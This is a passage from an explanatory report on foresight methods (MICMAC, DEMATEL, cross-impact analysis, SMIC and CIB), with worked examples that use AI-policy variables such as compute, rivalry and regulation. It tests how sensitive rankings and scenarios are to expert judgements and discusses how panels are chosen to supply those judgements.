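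PageRank can give a different ranking because it scores a variable higher for being the only influence on something. Geopolitics is the only variable that acts on compute, so it gets all of compute's credit and rises from fifth to second. Incidents fall to fourth because other variables also act on each of their three targets. AI research stays first under all four formulas.

DEMATEL studies often rank factors by measures other than influence. Dong adds each factor's influence to its dependence to get "centrality", and subtracts dependence from influence to get "causality". In the six-variable example, geopolitics has the highest centrality (2.98), followed by regulation (2.76) and AI research (2.72), while incidents have the highest causality (1.01). The same matrix and formula therefore give a different top-ranked variable depending on whether the analyst reports influence, centrality or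 causality.

Centrality is easy to misread because a factor can rank high without influencing any others. In Dong's study of 26 factors behind companies' financial risk, leaked or lost financial data ranks first for centrality and poor cash flow second, yet both have exactly zero influence on the other factors. They score highly because many other factors affect them, so they are worth monitoring but are poor candidates for the driver of the system.

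### Another method called MICMAC

Balouli finds that researchers now mostly use MICMAC as part of hybrid methods, which combine structural modelling with techniques for choosing between options on several criteria. Many of these hybrids use interpretive structural modelling (ISM), a method from 1973 that sorts factors into levels, with root causes at the bottom and final outcomes at the top.

ISM uses a matrix of 0s and 1s to determine only whether any path leads from one factor to another. Analysts put 1s on the diagonal and repeatedly multiply the matrix by itself, replacing every entry above zero with 1, until the matrix stops changing. They then sum the rows and columns of the resulting reachability matrix. A factor's row sum is its "driving power", the number of factors it can reach, including itself, and its column sum is its "dependence power". Dong and many other researchers call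 this last step MICMAC, although it doesn't count paths as Godet's method does, so one path from A to B scores the same as fifty.

In the six-variable example, every variable can reach every other, so all six have a driving power of 6 and a dependence power of 6, and the reachability version of MICMAC can't rank them. Godet's version works well with this much feedback, because a path from each variable to every other is one of the two conditions that guarantee a settled order. Arcade and colleagues describe a related difficulty with arranging variables in a hierarchy. They merge each group of variables connected by loops into one "macro variable", and admit that the hierarchy loses its value when most of the variables end up in a single group.

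In a system with few loops, reachability does produce a ranking, but it may differ sharply from DEMATEL's. Inadequate staff training ranks first in both of Dong's calculations, but other factors change position. Poor economic policy ranks 21st of 26 for influence under DEMATEL and joint third for driving power, because its effects are weak but reach several other factors. Placing the accounting department together with other departments ranks third under DEMATEL and joint 13th for driving power, because it strongly affects one factor and reaches no others.

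In *Analysis of Internet of Things Implementation Barriers in the Cold Supply Chain*, Ahmad, Islam and colleagues (2024) apply ISM, its version of MICMAC and then DEMATEL to 13 barriers. They describe the DEMATEL stage as validating the causal relationships. A second calculation can reveal mistakes in the first and show which results depend on the formula, but it cannot show that the relationships are real, because both calculations start from people's judgements about them.

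Analysts also have to decide which links are strong enough to keep. *A Multicriteria Decision Making Approach to Study the Barriers to the Adoption* (2019), a DEMATEL study of autonomous vehicles, draws only influences at least one standard deviation above the average. That leaves 17 influences, which form 10 feedback loops. The cut-off is a convention, and a lower one would add more arrows to the diagram and probably more loops.

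### Adding or removing one arrow

Adding an arrow from compute to geopolitics lifts compute from last place to joint third. The arrow would be easy to defend, since governments compete over access to advanced chips. With it, the row sums at path length five are 73 for AI research, 67 for incidents, 54 for both compute and regulation, 48 for geopolitics and 46 for public opinion.

Public opinion drops from fourth to last, although no score in its row or column has changed. Both public opinion and geopolitics act on regulation, but public opinion also acts on geopolitics, while geopolitics also acts on compute. Compute now has more influence than geopolitics, so geopolitics overtakes public opinion.

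Adding the missing arrow from regulation to incidents changes the ranking more. Regulation then comes first with 106, incidents second with 98 and AI research third with 95.

The matrix has 30 off-diagonal cells, and an analyst can test each by switching it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. At path length five, AI research stays in sole first place in 23 of the 30 cases, ties for first in one and loses first place in six. The full ranking stays the same in only four cases.

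| Variable | Original rank | Highest rank after one change | Lowest rank after one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Incidents | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Regulation | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Public opinion | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Geopolitics | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Compute | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Regulation can rank anywhere from first, when the arrow to incidents is added, to last, when its arrow to AI research is removed. AI research never falls below third. It is therefore safe to say of this matrix that AI research is among the three most influential variables, but not that regulation is third. The 30 changes aren't equally plausible, since probably nobody would deny that compute affects AI research, so 23 out of 30 is not the chance that the leader is right.

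Díaz and Vargas (2015), in *On the stability of the PWP method*, vary how strong a link is as well as whether it exists. They take a chain of six variables with links of strength 1, add one more link and gradually strengthen it, ranking the variables by influence plus dependence. Variable 3 starts in joint first place, is fourth once the new link's strength reaches 0.69 and is last once it reaches 7. On the usual scale, changing the new link from average (2) to strong (3) changes which variable ranks first.

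Díaz and Vargas regard sensitivity to the data as good in itself, since a ranking that ignored its inputs would be useless. That is reasonable for networks built from records, such as their example of trade between countries. Sensitivity is less desirable when the inputs are expert scores, because two competent people may well disagree about whether a link is average or strong.

Changing a few scores can disturb the rankings even in a large matrix, which has more cells to absorb an error. In *Sensitivity analysis in the Scenario Method*, Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues tested a real matrix with 50 variables, from a study of rural France that accompanies Godet's software. They used an optimisation program to search for the changes that would most disturb the indirect rankings, altering no more than 30 of the 2,500 cells by one point each. They measured the disturbance by edit distance,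 the number of edits needed to turn one list into another, and added the distances for influence and dependence, giving a maximum of 100. Changing one cell could produce a distance of about 18, and changing fewer than four could produce more than 30.

Those numbers don't show whether the important variables moved, so the team examined the single-cell change in detail. The change gave food demand a weak influence on how the territory is administered. In the indirect influence ranking, the variables in 11th and 12th place swapped, and food demand rose from 29th to 27th. In the dependence ranking, administrative organisation rose from 49th to 45th. None of the top ten moved in any ranking. By the standard definition of edit distance, the shifts the team lists in the indirect rankings amount to at most eight edits, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 18.

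The result is still mildly reassuring for anyone who wants only a list of leading variables from a large matrix. The program searched for the most disruptive changes, so an ordinary mistake should usually do less harm. But it counted all rank changes equally, and a search that targeted the top ten might have found a cell that disturbs them. Some cells appeared in 12 of the 23 best solutions, and a team with limited time could recheck those first.

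### Splitting a variable

The six-variable example treats AI research as one variable. It could just as well use two, capabilities research and safety research, which covers alignment, control and interpretability. The arrows come from the informal list behind the example. Compute acts on both kinds of research, and regulation acts on both and on geopolitics. Capabilities research acts on geopolitics, incidents and safety research. Safety research acts on incidents, public opinion, capabilities research and geopolitics. All the other arrows stay the same.

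| Variable | Row sum at length 5 | Rank among seven | Rank among six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 198 | 1 | 1 (as AI research) |
| Regulation | 175 | 2 | 3 |
| Capabilities research | 168 | 3 | 1 (as AI research) |
| Incidents | 147 | 4 | 2 |
| Compute | 132 | 5 | 6 |
| Geopolitics | 112 | 6 | 5 |
| Public opinion | 107 | 7 | 4 |

When AI research is split in two, incidents fall from second to fourth and public opinion from fourth to last. Compute passes geopolitics and public opinion without any new information about chips, because its one arrow to AI research becomes two, one to each half. Regulation gains an arrow in the same way. Incidents and public opinion gain none because they don't act directly on research.

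Safety research ranks first partly because of the same effect. It combines three entries from the original list, each with its own links, whereas capabilities research was a single entry. If the list had split capabilities into hardware efficiency, algorithms and data, and kept safety as one entry, capabilities might well have come first. The table therefore doesn't show that safety research shapes frontier AI more than capabilities research does.

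An analyst could offset the double counting by giving each of the two arrows from compute to research, and each of the two from regulation, half the weight of the original. If both halves of AI research also kept all its outgoing arrows and didn't act on each other, every other variable would have the same row sum as before. MICMAC's instructions don't include this correction, and a scale of 0, 1, 2 and 3 doesn't allow half values. A team can therefore unintentionally raise a variable's rank by describing the things that variable affects in more detail. Arcade and colleagues warn that whichever expertise dominates a group can strongly bias the results, and a group of machine learning researchers would probably divide research more finely than public opinion.

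### Replacing scores with ranges

Experts who call an influence "moderate" may not mean exactly 2. *A new fuzzy linguistic approach to qualitative cross impact analysis* (Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues, 2014) replaces each score with a fuzzy number, which has a lowest, a most plausible and a highest value. In the paper's main test, weak is (1, 1, 2), moderate is (1, 2, 3) and strong is (2, 3, 3). Cells with no influence stay empty. The calculation then follows MICMAC but adds and multiplies the lowest, middle and highest values separately. The ranking uses a weighted average of the three results, in which the middle one counts four times as much as each of the others.

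They applied this to the same 50-variable study of rural France and compared the new rankings with those from ordinary MICMAC using Kendall's tau-b, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is around 0 when they are unrelated. It was between 0.946 and 0.976 for the four rankings (direct influence, indirect influence, direct dependence and indirect dependence). Most of the changes near the top were small. For example, two variables had tied for third place in direct influence with a score of 46, but their ranges were 34 to 80 and 32 to 70, so the first moved up to second and the other ended up fourth.

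The close match is to be expected, because the middle values are the original scores and every "moderate" becomes vague in exactly the same way. An error in one cell could change the order more easily, because it favours one variable over the others. The fuzzy test shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on treating "strong" as exactly three, but it gives little evidence about whether missing or mistaken arrows would change the ranking.

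The ranges for indirect influence are very wide. The top variable scores about 56 trillion, with a range of 1.4 trillion to 2,220 trillion. This overlaps with the range of the last of the 50 variables, which is 0.2 trillion to 305 trillion. The overlap exaggerates the uncertainty in the ranking, because the ends of each range assume that every score in the matrix is at its lowest or highest at once. If the scores moved together like that, the variables would mostly keep their order. Still, the leading variables have the widest ranges, because they act on many others and the vagueness of each score accumulates.

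Besides handling vagueness, Fuzzy MICMAC shows how strong each variable's influence is, whereas the original only shows which variables have more influence than others. If one team scores every influence in its matrix as weak and another scores the same influences as strong, MICMAC produces identical rankings, because tripling every score multiplies all the row sums at a given path length by the same amount. Villacorta and colleagues therefore compare each variable's total with what it would be if every existing influence were weak, moderate or strong, and attach a verbal label. On their five-point version, the variable ranked first for indirect influence is labelled only "moderate".

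PWP's ranking can depend on the scale of the scores, but awkwardly, since Díaz and Vargas prove that multiplying every score by a number has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying λ by that number. In a chain of three variables with λ = 1, the middle variable has the largest sum of influence and dependence when all links are weak, but the two end variables overtake it when all links are strong. Ranking the chain by influence alone gives the same order at any scale.

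### Signs, delays and thresholds

Even after these tests, a score doesn't record whether an effect is an increase or a decrease, how long it takes, or whether it begins only past a certain point.

MICMAC adds up opposing effects when they should partly cancel. In the six-variable example, three paths of length three lead from incidents to AI research. An incident could worsen relations between states, which leads governments to gather more compute and speeds up research. Worse relations could also make governments reluctant to regulate, which speeds up research too. Or the incident could alarm the public, which leads to stricter regulation and slows research. MICMAC counts three paths, but if each arrow had a plus or minus sign, the two positive paths and one negative path would add up to 1.

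With signed scores, though, a variable with two strong effects in opposite directions could have a net influence near zero and drop out of the study, even though small changes in circumstances might make that influence clearly positive or negative. PWP accepts negative scores, as Díaz points out, but an analyst who uses them would do well to report the positive and negative paths separately. The arrow from regulation to incidents shows why. It put regulation in first place because rules can prevent accidents, and the calculation then counted everything that accidents cause as part of regulation's influence. A government could learn from this ranking that regulation matters, but not whether stricter rules would slow research, calm the public or ease rivalry.

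Delays matter because paths with the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time. An accident can change public opinion within days, while a decision to build chip factories affects compute only years later, yet each is a single arrow. DEMATEL and PWP give less weight to paths with more steps, which is sensible if each step takes time and weakens the effect, but they would still rank one slow step above three fast ones.

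Thresholds are even harder to fit into a matrix. Ten minor incidents might leave the law unchanged, while one severe incident might lead to a new regulator within months. A score of 2 for the effect of incidents on regulation describes neither case. Extra compute could also matter a great deal to a developer that lacks it and very little to one that mainly lacks good data.

Arcade and colleagues acknowledge these objections and mention simulation models that include signs, delays and curves for effects that accelerate, level off or break. Such models can separate the loops that amplify a change from those that dampen it. But Arcade and colleagues argue that these exercises have "never proved of real interest", and they give three reasons. The information is difficult to obtain, especially for qualitative variables. The assumptions multiply so fast that a credible model can't go much beyond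 20 variables. And a simulation follows effects through a fixed network, whereas long-range foresight is largely about how the network will change.

The first two reasons are strong for delays and thresholds, which few experts could estimate for a pair such as public opinion and geopolitics. They are weaker for signs, which only add a plus or minus to each cell, and Duperrin and Godet collected them in their original nuclear study. Disagreement about a sign is useful because it usually shows that the variable is too broad. For example, "regulation" slows research if it means licensing but may speed it up if it means clear rules that reassure investors. Splitting the variable would resolve the disagreement but would change the ranking again. The third reason applies to MICMAC too, since its matrix describes one network at one time, apart from the potential influences that a team can switch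 on.

Arcade and colleagues also defend the coarse scores. In their experience, knowing how strong the influences are adds much less than knowing which ones exist, especially in a complicated network. The tests above mostly support this. Blurring every score in the rural study hardly changed the order, but changing a single arrow in the small example replaced the top-ranked variable. A team should therefore spend its time deciding whether each influence exists, because the ranking is most sensitive to those decisions.

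Their broader defence is that structural analysis is a tool for linking ideas. Filling in the matrix makes people consider pairs of variables they would otherwise have missed and gives them a common language. On this view, an unstable ranking does little harm, because the arguments behind the arrows are the main result. That is persuasive when the people who use the ranking also filled in the matrix. It fails when someone gives the ranking alone to a minister who never heard the arguments. Reporting a range of ranks, such as first to sixth for regulation, would at least show the minister how uncertain the rank is, and naming the arrow responsible would show which question to ask.

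## How does cross-impact analysis turn pairwise judgements into scenarios?

Cross-impact analysis addresses questions such as whether strict regulation could survive alongside intense rivalry, which a ranking can't answer even if it shows that both matter. Experts still judge one pair at a time, and a calculation then identifies which combinations fit those judgements.

### Simulating events

In Gordon and Helmer's technique, analysts list events that either happen by a given year or don't. Gordon says most studies include between 10 and 40 events. Experts estimate an initial probability for each event, then ask of every pair, "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?"

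A program converts the answers into odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In Gordon's example, event 1 has a probability of 0.25, rising to 0.60 if event 2 happens. Its odds rise from 0.33 to 1.50, so event 2 multiplies them by 4.5. Odds are convenient because they have no upper limit, whereas repeatedly multiplying a probability could push it above 1.

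Each run of the simulation builds one scenario, much like a game of *Future*. The program tests the events in random order, using a random number instead of a die. After each test, it multiplies the odds of the other events by one set of ratios if the event happened and another if it didn't. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its new probability.

The simulation can also measure an event's influence. An analyst raises the event's probability, for example to represent a research programme, and sees how far the other probabilities move. Players of the original *Future* game could do something similar by "investing" in an event. Gordon notes that the best investment might be in a secondary event that made the desired one more likely, which is indirect influence in the sense used by MICMAC.

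The results depend on what the experts meant by an initial probability. If they judged each event in isolation, the simulation adds the interactions and should change their estimates. If they already took the other events into account, the simulation should roughly reproduce their estimates, and the exercise mainly checks whether those estimates are coherent. A questionnaire that leaves this unclear may collect both kinds of estimate.

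Ancelin and Godet criticised the early methods for adjusting probabilities. Researchers had proposed several formulas, none clearly better than the rest, and each gave a different result for the same example. Some adjusted probabilities even contradicted one another, although the adjustment should have removed contradictions.

### Correcting contradictory probabilities

Contradictions are easy to produce. Suppose, in an invented example, that event A is a tightening of chip export controls and event B is a delay to a leading AI model. An expert gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.4, and thinks B would have a probability of 0.9 if A happened. The probability of B must be the average of its probabilities with and without A, weighted by how likely each case is:

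P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A)

0.4 = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × P(B given not A)

The first term is already 0.45, so P(B given not A) would have to be −0.1, which is impossible. With these initial probabilities, P(B given A) can't exceed 0.8.

A second rule is that the probability of both events happening must be the same whichever event the calculation starts from, so P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(B) × P(A given B). Gordon's illustrative table breaks this rule. The probability that events 1 and 2 both happen is 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.125, starting from event 1, but 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.24, starting from event 2. The numbers make sense if "given event 2" means that event 2 happens first, because the two results then describe different sequences. But they aren't ordinary conditional probabilities, which don't depend on the order of events.

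Duperrin and Godet developed SMIC (*Systèmes et matrices d'impacts croisés*, or "cross-impact systems and matrices") to correct such sets. SMIC treats an expert's answers as imperfect glimpses of an overall picture of the future. With N events there are 2ᴺ possible scenarios, and SMIC looks for scenario probabilities πₖ that come as close as possible to the answers. As Ancelin and Godet describe it, the program minimises a sum of squared differences over the pairs of events i and j:

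Σ [P(i given j) × P(j) − Σₖ tᵢⱼₖπₖ]² + Σ [P(i given not j) × P(not j) − Σₖ sᵢⱼₖπₖ]²

Here tᵢⱼₖ is 1 if both events happen in scenario k and 0 otherwise, and sᵢⱼₖ is 1 if i happens and j doesn't. The πₖ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Any probabilities calculated from such a set obey both rules automatically.

In the invented example, suppose the expert gives the three remaining answers in the table. The two estimates of the probability that both events happen are 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9) and 0.32 (0.4 × 0.8), and the closest single value is their average, 0.385. The probability of B alone is 0.05, of A alone 0.12 and of neither 0.445. Recalculating the original judgements from these four probabilities gives a coherent set.

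| Judgement | Expert's answer | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) | 0.50 | 0.505 |
| P(B) | 0.40 | 0.435 |
| P(B given A) | 0.90 | 0.762 |
| P(A given B) | 0.80 | 0.885 |
| P(B given not A) | 0.10 | 0.101 |
| P(A given not B) | 0.20 | 0.212 |

The corrected set is the nearest coherent one, but not necessarily the one the expert would choose. The expert's only mistake may have been the 0.90, yet the correction also changed P(B) and P(A given B). Gordon would let the participants choose which estimates to change, but this is hard to do by post, which is how Godet's teams usually ran SMIC surveys.

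Pairwise answers also don't determine the probabilities of whole scenarios once there are three or more events. SMIC chooses the solution that makes the most probable scenario as probable as possible. Ancelin and Godet justify this by arguing that most experts consider one future clearly more likely than the others.

That assumption can have a large effect. Suppose three events each have a probability of 50%, and each pair has a 25% chance of happening together. All eight scenarios could then be equally likely, at 12.5% each. Under SMIC's rule, four scenarios would instead get 25% each and the other four zero, even though the expert never said that any of those four was impossible.

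Godet describes a 1977 SMIC survey on nuclear power in 2000, which received nearly 90 replies from 30 countries. His team reduced the answers to five yes-or-no questions about nuclear power, opposition to it, new energy sources, oil and economic growth, which give 32 possible scenarios. The 15 most probable had almost 80% of the total probability, compared with 47% if all 32 were equally likely. Five scenarios had zero or near-zero probability, and Godet took them to show what the experts thought impossible. The least probable was strong growth without nuclear power, oil or new energy sources, which does look implausible. The team averaged results from several groups of experts so that a zero from one group wouldn't determine the result. An analyst should still check whether a zero comes from the answers or from SMIC's choice among solutions.

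Godet cared less about whether such probabilities proved correct than about who believed what, because people act on the future they expect. In a 1975 survey, experts close to the American government and the oil companies mostly doubted that OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, would break up, while experts from OPEC's member countries often thought it probable. OPEC could learn from the survey that others considered it stronger than it considered itself, which it could not have learned from a ranking of variables.

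### Scoring states instead of events

CIB uses scores rather than probabilities to describe how strongly one state of a variable promotes or hinders a state of another. The scores commonly run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no effect. According to ZIRIUS, the judgements can come from experts, stakeholders or published literature.

The illustrative example below has three variables with two states each. AI progress is fast or slow, rivalry between states is high or low, and regulation is strict or light. For brevity, the table gives scores for only one state of each affected variable. The opposite state gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the +2 for high rivalry in the first row also means −2 for low rivalry.

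| Current state | Effect on fast progress | Effect on high rivalry | Effect on strict regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Slow progress | – | −1 | −1 |
| High rivalry | +2 | – | −2 |
| Low rivalry | −1 | – | +2 |
| Strict regulation | −2 | −1 | – |
| Light regulation | +1 | 0 | – |

In this invented world, rivalry leads governments to support AI research and makes them reluctant to restrict it, while better relations let them agree on rules. Fast progress increases both rivalry and demand for regulation.

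The next step is to add up the scores acting on each state. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, gives the standard formula. For a combination z, the total for state l of variable j is

θⱼ,ₗ(z) = Σ Cᵢ→ⱼ(zᵢ, l)

where the sum covers every variable i other than j, zᵢ is the state of variable i in the combination, and C is the score for its effect on state l. The list of totals for all the states of a variable is its impact balance.

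A combination is consistent if every variable is in the state with the highest total, or tied for it. The combination of fast progress, high rivalry and light regulation is consistent. Fast progress gets +2 from high rivalry and +1 from light regulation, for a total of +3, against −3 for slow progress. High rivalry gets +2 from fast progress and nothing from light regulation, for a total of +2. Strict regulation gets +1 from fast progress and −2 from high rivalry, for a total of −1, against +1 for light regulation.

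Applying the same test to all eight combinations gives the table below. A positive total favours the state named in the column heading, a negative total favours its opposite, and zero is a tie.

| Combination | Fast | High | Strict | States under pressure to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, strict | 0 | +1 | −1 | Regulation |
| **Fast, high, light** | +3 | +2 | −1 | None |
| Fast, low, strict | −3 | +1 | +3 | Progress, rivalry |
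| Fast, low, light | 0 | +2 | +3 | Rivalry, regulation |
| Slow, high, strict | 0 | −2 | −3 | Rivalry, regulation |
| Slow, high, light | +3 | −1 | −3 | Progress, rivalry |
| **Slow, low, strict** | −3 | −2 | +1 | None |
| Slow, low, light | 0 | −1 | +1 | Regulation |

Two combinations are consistent. In one, states race and leave AI lightly regulated. In the other, relations are calm, rules are strict and progress is slow. The experts in this example would have judged only pairs, not whole scenarios, and some of their judgements count against these combinations. For example, fast progress favours strict regulation (+1), but in the first combination high rivalry outweighs this.

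### Moving from an inconsistent combination to a stable one

CIB can also show where an inconsistent combination leads. A procedure called succession moves variables to their highest-scoring states, recalculates the totals and repeats. If it reaches a combination that no longer changes, that combination is a consistent scenario, which Ross calls a fixed-point attractor.

In the usual version all the variables move at once. Starting from slow progress, high rivalry and light regulation, progress becomes fast and rivalry becomes low. Low rivalry and fast progress then push regulation to strict, while fast progress pushes rivalry back to high. Finally, high rivalry pushes regulation back to light, and the process ends at fast, high and light. (If two states tie, the variable here keeps the one it has.)

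Analysts can instead change one variable at a time, starting with the one under most pressure, and may reach a different final scenario. For example, the starting point might be slow progress, high rivalry and strict regulation. If all the variables change at once, rivalry falls and regulation loosens, then low rivalry brings strict regulation back, and the process ends with slow progress, low rivalry and strict regulation. If only one changes at a time, regulation loosens first, which lets high rivalry speed up progress, and the process ends with fast progress, high rivalry and light regulation. The scores are the same in both cases. The outcome depends on whether regulation loosens before rivalry falls, and the matrix contains no information about that order.

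Succession may also enter a cycle. Suppose frequent AI incidents lead to strict rules, strict rules make incidents rare, rare incidents lead to lighter rules, and light rules make incidents frequent. With only these two variables, no combination is consistent, and succession cycles through all four. An analyst who looked only for consistent scenarios would find none, even though alternately tightening and relaxing the rules is a plausible future.

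For larger systems, analysts commonly do these calculations with ScenarioWizard, a program from the method's developers. Ross has published an open-source alternative called PyCIB. A system of 15 variables with three states each has more than 14 million combinations. Ross considers that too many to test exhaustively in his application, so PyCIB starts from a given combination and follows succession until it reaches a stable one.

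### What CIB adds to an influence ranking

An analyst can rank the variables in the example by influence by ignoring the signs and adding up the scores in each variable's rows. Rivalry comes first with 7, followed by progress with 5 and regulation with 4. Suppose the experts had made the opposite judgement about rivalry's effect on regulation, so that high rivalry promotes strict rules (+2) and low rivalry hinders them (−2). A government might, for example, regulate AI companies more tightly because it regards them as strategic assets. The ranking would stay the same, but both consistent scenarios would change. Regulation would switch from light to strict in the scenario with fast progress and high rivalry, and from strict to light in the one with slow progress and low rivalry.

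CIB also lets each state of a variable have its own effects. In the example, strict regulation reduces rivalry slightly, but light regulation has no effect on it. An influence matrix has only one cell for the effect of regulation on rivalry, so a team would have to average the effects of the two states or score only one.

The larger gain is that CIB can exclude combinations. A minister who hopes for fast progress with low rivalry learns that, on these judgements, neither strict nor light regulation makes that combination stable. Both put upward pressure on rivalry, and strict regulation also puts pressure on progress to slow. The minister would need something outside the matrix, such as a treaty, or would have to show that one of the scores was wrong. An Iranian study has applied CIB to the development of AI itself.

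These advantages require many more judgements. An influence matrix for 15 variables has 210 cells. With three states per variable, each cell becomes a block of nine, for a total of 1,890. A team might therefore use a ranking to cut a long list to the 10 or 15 variables that CIB can handle, but it would risk dropping a variable because of a doubtful judgement about one influence.

CIB scenarios can also be sensitive to a single score. In the original example, high rivalry affects strict regulation by −2. Changing this to 0 gives strict regulation a total of +1 when progress is fast and rivalry is high. The fast, high, strict scenario then replaces fast, high, light as a consistent scenario, with progress tied between fast and slow. With a score of −1, both scenarios are consistent because strict and light regulation are tied. The slow, low, strict scenario remains consistent in all three cases.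 Changing the score to 0 has a small effect on the ranking, moving rivalry from sole first place to a tie with progress, but a company preparing for fast progress and high rivalry would have to plan for strict rules instead of light ones.

Adding up scores assumes that opposing influences offset each other. Strict regulation (−2) and high rivalry (+2), for example, cancel out in their effect on progress. In practice, a licensing law might stop a project however strongly the government wanted to win a race, or a government might exempt its national champion from the law. CIB can represent either possibility only if the analyst changes the scores or adds a special rule.

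### Why a consistent scenario may be unlikely

The consistency test compares the pressures within a combination and doesn't measure how often that combination would occur. Both consistent scenarios in the example pass by the same margins, with each scenario's states leading their opposites by 6 points for progress, 4 for rivalry and 2 for regulation. As with an influence matrix, experts who agree on every score may still disagree about how likely each scenario is.

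The share of starting points that lead to a scenario equals its probability only if all starting points are equally likely. In the example, four of the eight lead to the race and four to the calm alternative, counting the two scenarios themselves. If rivalry is already high, the eight aren't equally likely, so the even split doesn't mean a 50% chance of each. Two of the eight also lead to the other scenario when variables change one at a time.

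Inconsistent combinations can also last a long time. The combination "fast, high, strict" fails the test only because regulation is under slight pressure to loosen. Repealing a law may take years, and an election or an accident could intervene. The combination could last most of a decade without being stable in CIB's sense, so a planner who discards it may be discarding the conditions under which most decisions will be made.

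Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, point out that a scenario can pass the arithmetic test for consistency without being fully coherent as a narrative. Someone still has to explain how the states came about and why they would persist. Salo and colleagues also objected that tests of this kind may leave very few scenarios or none. This is a danger if an analyst treats everything that fails the test as impossible, but it matters less if the analyst also examines near misses and cycles.

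### Adding shocks and uncertain scores

Ordinary CIB assumes that the scores are correct and that nothing disturbs the system. Ross relaxes both assumptions in his 2026 paper, which had not yet been peer reviewed. He produces pathways, meaning sequences of combinations at successive dates, and asks why some pathways end differently from others.

His illustration concerns Germany's energy transition rather than AI. It uses a matrix of 15 variables with three states each, which Ross and Ross had obtained from a panel of experts simulated by a language model. Every pathway starts in 2025 with all the variables in their middle states and continues in five-year periods to 2050. Ross compares four types of run, with 500 runs for each line in his results:

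- A single large shock. Random changes disturb the scores in every period, and in 2030 Ross multiplies their basic size by 4.5.
- Different worlds. Three versions of the matrix represent a baseline, a faster transition and a world under stress, each with its own level of random disturbance.
- Uncertain scores. The program draws new scores in each period from a range around the panel's original ones, and also applies shocks.
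- Background shocks only. The original matrix stays in place while random disturbances affect both its scores and the totals calculated from them.

For the uncertain scores, the program draws each value from a normal distribution centred on the panel's score and cut off at −3 and +3. The panel gave every score a confidence level, and lower confidence means a wider spread. Ross and Ross convert the highest confidence into a standard deviation of 0.2 and the lowest into 1.5.

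If each judgement in the three-variable example has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the limits of the scale are ignored, the race and calm scenarios each remain consistent in about 69% of random draws. Regulation is the weak point in both, since it keeps its state in only 76% of draws. The 69% measures how well the test result survives errors in the scores, not how probable the scenario is.

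Ross also measures how far a pathway is from stability. For each variable, he subtracts the highest total among its other states from the total of its current state. The lowest result is the scenario's consistency margin. A negative margin means at least one variable is under pressure to change. In the three-variable example, the race scenario has a margin of +2, while the fast, low, strict scenario has a margin of −6 because progress is under pressure to change. A pathway's "disequilibrium burden" is the sum of the negative margins along it, with their signs reversed.

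In the runs with a single large shock, an average of 43% of periods ended in an inconsistent combination, and the mean burden was 16.5, or roughly 6.4 points per inconsistent period. Some of this instability came from the limit Ross put on succession, which he stopped after at most seven changes of a single variable in each period. He set the limit because the original matrix has one dominant stable scenario, in which emissions are on course for net zero, the grid is strong and investment is high, and most periods would otherwise have ended there.

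All four types of run tend towards that scenario. The share of pathways on course for net zero rises sharply in 2030, and the share with high emissions stays at or near zero almost everywhere. This is true even of the stress version of the matrix, whose scores Ross adjusted so that an unfavourable outcome could dominate. Only the runs with uncertain scores produced a noticeable number of pathways ending in high emissions (14 out of 500, or 2.8%). This was the only outcome that met Ross's definition of unexpected, which is that it occurs at least once but in fewer than 15% of runs.

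The result is a useful warning that a single set of scores can hide an outcome, but the figure of 2.8% means little by itself. Ross widens the uncertainty steadily until the standard deviations in 2050 are six times those in 2025, whereas Ross and Ross had widened them by only half. Under Ross and Ross's conversion, a score with the lowest confidence would have a standard deviation of 9 by 2050, on a scale only six points wide. If the panel's score was 0, about three-quarters of the draws would land on −3 (the strongest possible hindrance) or +3 (the strongest possible support), with each equally likely.

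The comparison between types of run is also loosely controlled, as Ross acknowledges. Runs with uncertain scores and runs with background shocks differ in the size and persistence of their shocks and in how they treat the scores, so the 14 pathways can't be attributed to uncertain scores alone. The three worlds also differ in their matrices and their level of disturbance. Ross did no full sensitivity analysis and doesn't claim that the results would hold under other settings. A cleaner test would change one feature at a time, which PyCIB allows.

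He describes CIB over time as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and rejects its use as a quantitative forecast or as a basis for appraising policies. The analyst chooses the dates on the pathways, because the scores don't determine how many changes fit into five years. An analyst studying AI could use the same design to find which scenarios depend on doubtful scores, and then ask experts about those scores, without reporting the share of runs as a probability.

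## How are the judgements obtained from experts, and how reliable are they?

The scores in an influence matrix come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining judgements from experts. An organiser chooses a panel, agrees definitions with its members, asks them about every pair of variables and combines their answers. The finished matrix does not show whether the panel discussed a score at length or guessed it.

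### Choosing the panel

Arcade and colleagues want a panel from as many disciplines as possible but with no more than 12 people, because a larger group struggles to hold a lively discussion. If more than 20 people take part, they split the participants into two groups. They also ask a steering committee to check the list of variables for omissions. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend 5 to 20 experts with varied knowledge. They cite two experiments with panels of 3 to 11 people, neither of which found a clear link between panel size and accuracy. Leaving out a field of expertise is therefore probably a bigger problem than having one fewer expert.

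For the six-variable example, the panel would need people who know about chip supply, AI research, international relations, technology law, accidents and public opinion. Even then, each score concerns a pair of variables, and no specialist would know both well. For example, compute appears in 10 of the 30 pairs, and the chip specialist would know only compute well in each.

Much of the knowledge that AI panels need is also held inside a few companies. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) note that outside experts often need confidential information, that some refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that companies may withhold the most sensitive material even from those who sign. An organiser may therefore have to choose between insiders with a stake in the answer and outsiders who don't know the latest results. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting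 Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) cites research warning that the experts who assess AI's effects may have similar experiences, skewed demographic backgrounds and biases they don't notice.

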